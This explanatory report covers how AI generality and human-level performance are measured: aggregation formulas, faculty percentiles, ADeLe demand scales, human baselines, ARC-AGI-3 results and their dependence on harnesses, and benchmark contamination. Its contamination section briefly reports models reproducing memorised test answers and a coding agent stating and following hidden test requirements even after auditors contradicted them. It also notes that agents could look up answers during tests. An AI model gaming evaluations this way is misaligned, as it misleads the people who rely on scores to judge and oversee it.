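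Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula is undefined at 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1, it gives the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of 1/s for each score. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

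Suppose a system scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities.

- The arithmetic mean is 280/4 = 70.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, or about 52.
- The harmonic mean is 4/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 30.

If a regulatory duty applied to systems scoring 50 or more, this system would be covered under the first two formulas and exempt under the third. The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. A system that scored 60 on everything would get 60 from all three formulas, so it would rank below the uneven system on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

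Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of picking one mean. The uneven system above scores about 51. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

These lower scores are less rigorous than they look because they depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of competence. Using one millionth of full marks gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, while using 1% would give about 39. Nobody has measured whether GPT-5's memory is closer to a millionth or a hundredth of a person's.

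The same problem affects Fourati's example of a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. Fourati interprets this steep rise as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability can add a lot to overall coherence. That may be true, but with the 1% floor the geometric mean would have risen from 39 to 55, so more than half of the roughly 39-point rise comes from the choice of floor.

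Fourati also offers some outside evidence. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on another hard benchmark, close to its score of 7. This evidence is weak because a model's percentage depends on how hard the designers made the questions. An easier set of puzzles would have seemed to support the arithmetic mean instead.

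The best mean depends on how the score will be used. A strict mean suits testing a claim that a system is as general as a person, because one crippling weakness is a good reason to reject that claim. It is less suitable for a threshold meant to catch dangerous systems. A system that scores 100 out of 100 on nine abilities and 1 on hearing has an arithmetic mean of 90 and a harmonic mean of 9, but its poor hearing would do little to stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Using the harmonic mean would therefore delay the safety duty. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run complex cyberattacks on infrastructure, could arrive before AGI. A regulator worried about such systems would do better to look at the highest relevant scores than at any average.

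### Placing a system among people

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids the problem of combining abilities by giving no total score. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten could not do some real-world tasks that most people can.

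In the first of three testing stages, researchers give the system a broad set of tasks for each mental ability. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the system cannot have seen the answers. The tasks should also vary in format, because people and AI systems can both do unusually well or badly on one style of question. A third party should audit the tasks and the results.

Next, a large group of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want the sample to be broad enough to show the range of human ability, but they require this schooling because they also want to know how a system would handle real situations, which often call for knowledge from formal education. Including adults who left school earlier would probably lower the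 human scores on many of the tasks, which would make the same system look better.

Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outscores on each faculty. If 1,000 people take part and the system outscores 640 of them on memory and 300 on social cognition, it is at the 64th percentile for memory and the 30th for social cognition. Because each faculty has its own percentile, the researchers don't have to decide how much memory counts relative to social cognition. They still have to weight tasks within each faculty, since the results of several memory tasks must be combined into one memory score.

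Burnell and colleagues describe a few profiles that such testing might produce. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle in at least some real-world situations, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. Calling the second system "as good as the average person" would undersell it, because few people are above the median on every faculty. If every pair of the ten faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly as human mental tests do, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be. Under the same assumptions, the share for *n* faculties is 1/(*n* + 1). A law that applied to systems "at or above the human median in every faculty" would therefore set a standard that about ten in eleven people in the sample would fail.

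Percentiles also cannot measure further progress once a system beats everyone in the sample, and in a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on one or two individuals. Burnell and colleagues decided against requiring a system to match the best person in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They also list other sources of error, including tasks that fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different results when they repeat a complex task.

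The framework's main weakness is that it is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. They are working with academic researchers on new tests.

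The two lists of ten differ on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the total score, and GPT-5 gets only 3 of those 10 points, partly because it responds slowly to images and sound. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed, but they leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A faster data centre could therefore raise a model's AGI score on the first list without improving any of the faculties on the second.

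The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes human-level performance in words instead of percentiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in 2025, cover nine areas, from language to robotics, with five levels in each. The top level describes performance equivalent to a human's. Policymakers can read the levels easily, but deciding which level a system has reached takes a good deal of expert judgement.

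### Matching abilities to the demands of tasks

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, starts from tasks instead of people. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, according to how much of each ability the task requires. In an example from *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, a simple sum would rate low on quantitative reasoning and an olympiad proof much higher.

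Written guidelines define each level. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on ADeLe, these guidelines describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly, and a language model automatically applies them to each question. Not all of the scales measure mental abilities in the usual sense. One scale, mentioned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), measures how unusual the task is, which is useful to know because a model may answer a common question from memory.

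Once the tasks have ratings, researchers run a model on them and see how its success rate falls as the demand for one ability rises. The model's score for that ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Here is an invented example for logical reasoning:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 96% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The 50% point must be somewhere between levels 3 and 4. A standard S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, gives a more exact reading. Its formula is

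chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where *d* is the demand level, *a* is the model's ability and *k* is how steeply the curve falls. When *d* equals *a*, the exponent is 0 and the chance is exactly one half. The curve that fits these success rates has *k* = 1.79 and *a* = 3.77, so the model's ability is about 3.8.

An advantage of the ability score over an ordinary test score is that it doesn't depend on how hard the test is. The model would average 88% on a test split evenly between level 2 and level 3 questions and 25% on one split evenly between levels 4 and 5, but its ability score would be 3.8 on both. A reader who saw only the averages might think they came from two very different models, or that one of the tests was faulty.

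Microsoft attributes a long-running disagreement over whether AI can reason to differences in how demanding the tests are. The same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one, so researchers using different tests reached opposite conclusions. Some tests also required things other than reasoning, such as specialised knowledge. These differences explain much of the conflict between the scores, but they don't show whether a model gets its answers the way a person would.

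For safety purposes, 50% is an arbitrary place to read the curve. The model in the example has an ability of 3.8 but solves one in ten problems at level 5. If its attempts were independent, ten tries at a typical level-5 problem would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to misuse it might accept those odds, particularly if failed attempts had no consequences. A cautious regulator could read the curve where success falls to 10%, which would rate the same model's ability at 5.0.

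Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands makes it possible to predict whether the model will succeed. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in chemistry will probably fail a task that demands 3 in logic and 4 in chemistry, because its chemistry is too weak. Microsoft reports that such predictions were about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both released in 2024, and that they did better than traditional methods.

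That is a promising result, but 88% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the tasks. The figure also combines two kinds of error. A company choosing a model for customer service would worry about unexpected failures, while a regulator would worry more about a model succeeding at dangerous tasks that the method predicted it would fail.

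Errors in the ratings would cause errors in the scores. If the language model that rates the tasks put all of them one level too high, the ability in the example would come out as 4.8 instead of 3.8. The scale also stops at 5, so when a model succeeds more than half the time on the hardest tasks available, researchers can only extrapolate its 50% point. They would also need to know how people do on tasks at the same levels to say what kind of person a 3.8 corresponds to.

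### Whether human categories fit machines

All these schemes take at least some of their categories from the study of people or animals. A sceptic can object that these categories describe evolved minds with small working memories and slow reactions, and that a machine's abilities may fall into different categories.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has more evidence behind it than any other account of human abilities. These are good reasons to list those abilities, but they don't establish measurement invariance between people and machines.

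Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with lasers. Even reading works differently. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it directly as tokens and never has to make out letters on a page. Burnell and colleagues therefore compare results, however they are achieved, so an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in print. Similarly, they assess how well a system keeps track of information over time, not whether it has separate short-term and long-term memories like a person's.

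An AI assistant's memory score can depend on whether its tools are tested with it. An assistant that cannot store new memories internally might still keep excellent notes and look things up when it needs them. Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant together with its built-in tools, so the notes could earn it a high score for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that relying on very long inputs, or on searches of outside documents, hides a missing memory and creates a brittle illusion of general ability. They may be right that such workarounds fail on projects that last for weeks. But if the notes work well enough for a harmful task, the harm is the same whether or not the system can store memories internally.

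Alternatively, ADeLe suggests judging the categories by how well ability scores predict which new tasks a model will pass. If the scores predict this well, the categories are useful even if nothing inside the model resembles the human abilities they are named after.

 

The forecasts so far concern questions from public benchmarks, however, and success on those may be a poor guide to longer and messier work.

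Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter in practice. A system that could not plan, for example, would probably struggle with long tasks with many steps. But they say that researchers still need to demonstrate these relationships, and that a company deploying a system for a particular job must also test it on that job. They would also measure a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, because two systems with identical profiles could differ in how often they take risks. Until researchers have shown how the faculties relate to behavior in practice, a regulator who learns that a system is at the 80th percentile for planning will not know how much more harm it could do than one at the 60th.

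## How people are tested for comparison, and what the ARC-AGI puzzles showed

Any claim that an AI system is at "human level", or at some percentile of people, depends on a human baseline. To make one, researchers recruit people to do the same tasks as the system, then reduce their results to a single figure. They decide what to pay people, how long they get, which tools they can use, whether they can practise first and how to calculate the figure. Each of these decisions can widen or narrow the measured gap between people and the system, even if the system stays the same.

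### How testing conditions move the baseline

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured the effect of two such decisions using questions about pictures. Their 153 participants answered 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks. Each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short to move one's eyes, or for as long as the person wanted. People saw the question either before the picture or only afterwards. The online participants, who made up most of the group, got these results:

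| Time to look | Question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen beat the people in the first row, but only six beat the people in the last row.

An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition, and Kang and colleagues recommend comparing models with people who read the question first and take their time. But readers of most published baselines can't tell what the conditions were. In an audit of 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may still have been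 careful.

Published baselines can also be hard to reproduce. On V\*, a test that involves small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% at best. The comparison is rough, because they answered a sample of the questions in a different format and could not zoom in. The format alone can matter a good deal, since people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the benchmarks' original answer options (up to five) than when they chose between two.

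Better reporting would fix part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should publish about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable shortfalls, although the weakest areas were sample questions and the conditions under which the models took the tests.

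Even a well-run study produces a range of human scores, which a single figure hides. Suppose everyone scores 50% on one test, while scores on another are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average is 50% on both. A system that scored 60% on each would beat everybody on the first test but only 60% of people on the second. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission on how to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. They also warn that a few outliers can distort an average, as in the Putnam Competition, where the average score was about five times the median.

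Burden and colleagues see choosing whom to test as a key challenge. A test of scientific reasoning will give a higher baseline if the participants have science degrees, while a test of everyday language may call for a broad public sample. If every benchmark tests a different group of people, a regulator cannot combine the results. Burden and colleagues suggest screening participants, recording their education and experience, and giving different groups some of the same questions, so that statisticians can put all the scores on a common scale.

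### One person in 100,000

Burden and colleagues want to score AI models on the ADeLe demand levels, with each level tied to the share of people who can do the task. One person in ten would succeed at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in 10^*l* at level *l*. A model's score would then show how rare its level of ability is among people. Tying a scale to a human population in this way is called norming.

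The lower levels are easy to norm because a few dozen answers per question are enough. Level 5 is hard to confirm because only one person in 100,000 succeeds. A sample of 100,000 people would have a 63% chance of including at least one person who succeeds, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 people.

Since nobody is going to do this, Burden and colleagues propose testing people on tasks of middling difficulty and extending the curve upwards with a statistical model. Small errors at the lower levels then grow quickly. Suppose that 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them succeed at level 1. At level 2 we would expect 10 successes, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 5 to 16. If the success rate keeps falling by the same factor at each level, we would estimate that one person in 1.6 million would succeed at level 5 based on 5 successes, or one in 15,000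 based on 16. These estimates for the same population differ by a factor of about 100.

Researchers can also recruit specialists for the hardest tasks. This can show that somebody can do them, but not how rare such people are. Burden and colleagues accept that the top of the scale will have to rely partly on extrapolation and expert judgement.

In Burden and colleagues' own trial, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 averaged 5.33 on the existing levels, which researchers have not yet calibrated using human test results. If those levels did match the proposed human scale, o1 would already have been beyond the point that anyone could check directly.

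### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests have one of the best-documented human baselines in AI research. They grew out of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Testing this requires unfamiliar problems, because a high score on familiar ones may only reflect practice. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose technical paper on the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), extends the idea to AGI. By the paper's definition, an AGI could learn everything that people can, with no more experience than they need.

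ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. Language models did badly on these puzzles for years, even as they grew much larger. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. General-purpose models made real progress only in late 2024, with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

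ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that require several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. That December, the start-up Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles, well above human level, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

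The foundation suspects practice explains some of this. ARC puzzles are easy to generate and check, so a developer could train a model on millions of them, deliberately or by accident. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written working used ARC's number code for colours, although the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had evidently seen ARC material, but this does not show how much it helped. On Chollet's definition, such practice makes a high score less impressive, because the system needed more experience to reach it.

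ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. In tu93, for example, which is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, they must discover what the patrols do and how to win. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic notions, such as that objects persist and can collide. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

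ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI on how many actions (moves that affect the game) it takes to complete each level, compared with people. If people need *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, so taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights in a five-level game rising from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A system that matched people on the first four levels and never finished the fifth would score 10/15, or 67%. One that finished all five with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of success.

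### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. They varied in age, education and occupation, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. They were still not a random sample of people, since they all had to be able to spend 90 minutes at a San Francisco test centre on a weekday. Each received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. They had no notepad or computer tools.

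The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the way it chose the games guaranteed that figure. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers revised or dropped it unless at least two players finished every level. This requirement was also fairly easy to meet, since a game that only one person in ten could finish would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing with ten players.

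The success rates for individual games give a better idea of human performance. ARC Prize has published them for the 25 public games, and they vary widely:

| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All 25 games** | **342 attempts** | **145 successes** | **42%** |

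In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The foundation keeps the other 110 games private for official scoring and describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI, so the success rate on those was probably lower. No single person has shown that they can solve every game, since a session covered only about nine. The 100% figure combines the successes of different people, as does the higher of Epoch AI's two human scores on FrontierMath.

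However, 42% may understate what people could do if they tried harder. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit, so most of those who failed seem to have given up early. An extra $5 on top of a fee of at least $115 gave them little reason to persist. The foundation excluded the sessions of a few participants who abandoned the hard games to rush through easy ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. The same people might have scored noticeably higher if each success had paid more.

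The number of actions that an AI has to match on each level, *h* in the formula, is the median among only the players who completed that level. When an even number of people completed it, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two of the twelve people who tried sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the higher of their two counts. People who get that far are probably better than average at the game, which makes the baseline more demanding on the later levels, where the most points are.

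A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%. Someone who completed every level but took 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline would get 44%, and most people did not complete every level. ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, but found that one player's lucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach for everyone else. It switched to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% to give extra credit for beating the baseline. The two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. Because the extra credit can make up for a slow level, an AI can now score 100% without matching people on every level.

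### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when the foundation studied 160 of their games. Scores then rose steeply. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

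| Date reported | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the December figures come from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

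ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These figures come from a run in OpenAI's harness at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a separate run at lower reasoning effort.

Human players were much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its participants about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The score ignores this difference because it counts only moves in the game. A model can reason at length, or try out a hundred plans internally, and still record a single move, so "more efficient than people" means only that the model made fewer moves. The foundation chose this measure to capture how much experience of a game a player needs before mastering it, and it penalises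 systems that press keys at random until something works.

### What the harness changed

GPT-6 Astra got both scores on the same set of games. The main difference between the runs was what information the model could retain from one move to the next.

In the standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game and any notes it saved from earlier turns, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. A person playing under this rule would forget every thought they had not written down. The other harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and, when the conversation gets too long, condenses the earlier part so the model can still use it.

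OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics yet do so badly at simple games. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history tripled the model's score. No leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 under official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels in OpenAI's harness. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 had finished it.

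The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. In OpenAI's harness, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

Most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra came without OpenAI's harness. In the foundation's own harness, Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. The last 37 points of Astra's score did depend on OpenAI's harness, so the conclusion in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right.

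The fair score depends on the purpose of the comparison. The foundation defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. For comparing AI with people, the Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match, since the human players could also remember their recent thoughts. For a regulator, the higher score is more informative, because customers can use the developer's memory features too. OpenAI used the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and declared the benchmark saturated.

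Some harnesses help a model with much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, when the best official score was 7.8%. The foundation refuses to rank results on the public games because designers can study those games and build what they learn into the harness. It also has evidence that such help may not carry over to other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's memory features help with long tasks in general.

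ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own code. For tu93, the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, which can't be compared with the results of people who did not even have a notepad.

### What the foundation predicted, and why it does not call this AGI

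Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI, because an AI that finished a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Astra's results contradicted this. The foundation now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model either fails to learn how a game works or learns it and then plays about as efficiently as people do. The earlier prediction still holds for programs that rely on brute force.

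In *ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, the foundation had also argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to knowledge of a particular field, and that highly efficient adaptation was well out of reach for machines. Astra's success at games it had not seen before counts against that view. However, OpenAI might have trained the model on many similar games, which would have given it the knowledge it needed. The foundation had warned that developers could do this, but its analysis of Astra does not address whether OpenAI did.

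The foundation accepts that Astra passed human parity on its measure and calls the result a major milestone, but not AGI. This is consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It considers the games narrow because they have fixed rules, a clear way to win and no chance events, unlike much of what people do. The foundation's definition requires an AI to learn *any* skill as efficiently as a person. Success at 55 games on a grid can't establish that, although failure would have shown that Astra did not meet the definition.

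With ARC-AGI-3 close to saturated, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

Strong results no longer require a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard by running an open-source model for nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices in design and training, such as having the model record confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. The best models in the world had scored under 1% nine months earlier, but the contest uses different games from those in the table above, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

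The December results also show how much a legal threshold would depend on the harness. A law covering any model that scored at least 75% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness would have applied to Claude Fable 5.2 but not to GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. If the law had specified the Provider Adapter instead, it would have applied to both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

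## Why test scores do not settle how well AI reasons

Even when testers agree on a harness and a human comparison group, a score can misstate how well a system reasons. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability people use it to measure, and many AI tests fall short. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do well in controlled tests but less well in real conditions. They attribute it partly to tests that are out of date, cover too few kinds of task, or contain questions the systems saw in training.

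Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, separate the errors with a simple formula:

score = ability + bias + noise / validity

Bias is predictable error, such as the extra points a model gets for having seen the questions, and noise is random error. Validity here is a positive number that measures how well the questions separate the best systems. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the limit of what those systems can do, and adds less the more its content has leaked. If validity falls by half, the noise doubles.

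Repeated runs can average out noise but not bias. If a model's true ability is 60 and bias adds 15 points to its score, it will keep averaging 75 however often we test it. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate the size of either error from real scores, so the formula helps classify errors but not correct them.

### Training on the test

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers don't track or disclose it.

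SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of programming ability, asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks each repair with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped using it in early 2026. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning still included the setting's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

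OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns to elicit memorized material. Every model could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a further audit of that test.

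Contamination can also affect how a model approaches a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which a coding agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it in 23% of its attempts. The agent's predecessor never did this. The agent kept following the requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

The same paper proposes an adjusted score that counts every leaked question as wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 30 have leaked, including 27 that it got right. Its adjusted score is 53. That is probably too low, since the model might have solved some of the 27 even if they had not leaked. It got 53 of the 70 clean questions right, or 76%, which is a better estimate if the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

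Keeping the questions private only partly solves the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that contamination can also happen during the test, for example when an agent with internet access looks up the answers. It adds that even an uncontaminated score may be impossible to interpret if the testers don't report the harness they used and how much effort they put into elicitation.

Researchers can also check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. ConceptARC, public since 2023, is a set of simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles and checked them by hand. Eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones.

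Contamination may explain part of that drop, but some of the new puzzles may simply be harder. The counting puzzles display the count in a more complicated way. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, so the old scores would still have been a good guide for choosing the best model. But with a regulatory cut-off of 50%, the average model would have passed on the old puzzles and failed on the new ones.

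### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also reach a correct answer without using the idea the question was meant to test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens by asking three models to solve 480 ConceptARC tasks and state the rule they had used. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

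In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom shapes from a grid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the values that appeared least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

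OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the tasks right when it was given the grids as numbers and could use programming tools, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. So o3 solved at most 55% of the tasks using the intended idea. The human figure is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. People probably did better than o3 on this measure, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

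Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also flawed, because people saw the puzzles as pictures and might have used the colour codes too if they had received rows of numbers. The rule a model states may not be the one it used, although the stated rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

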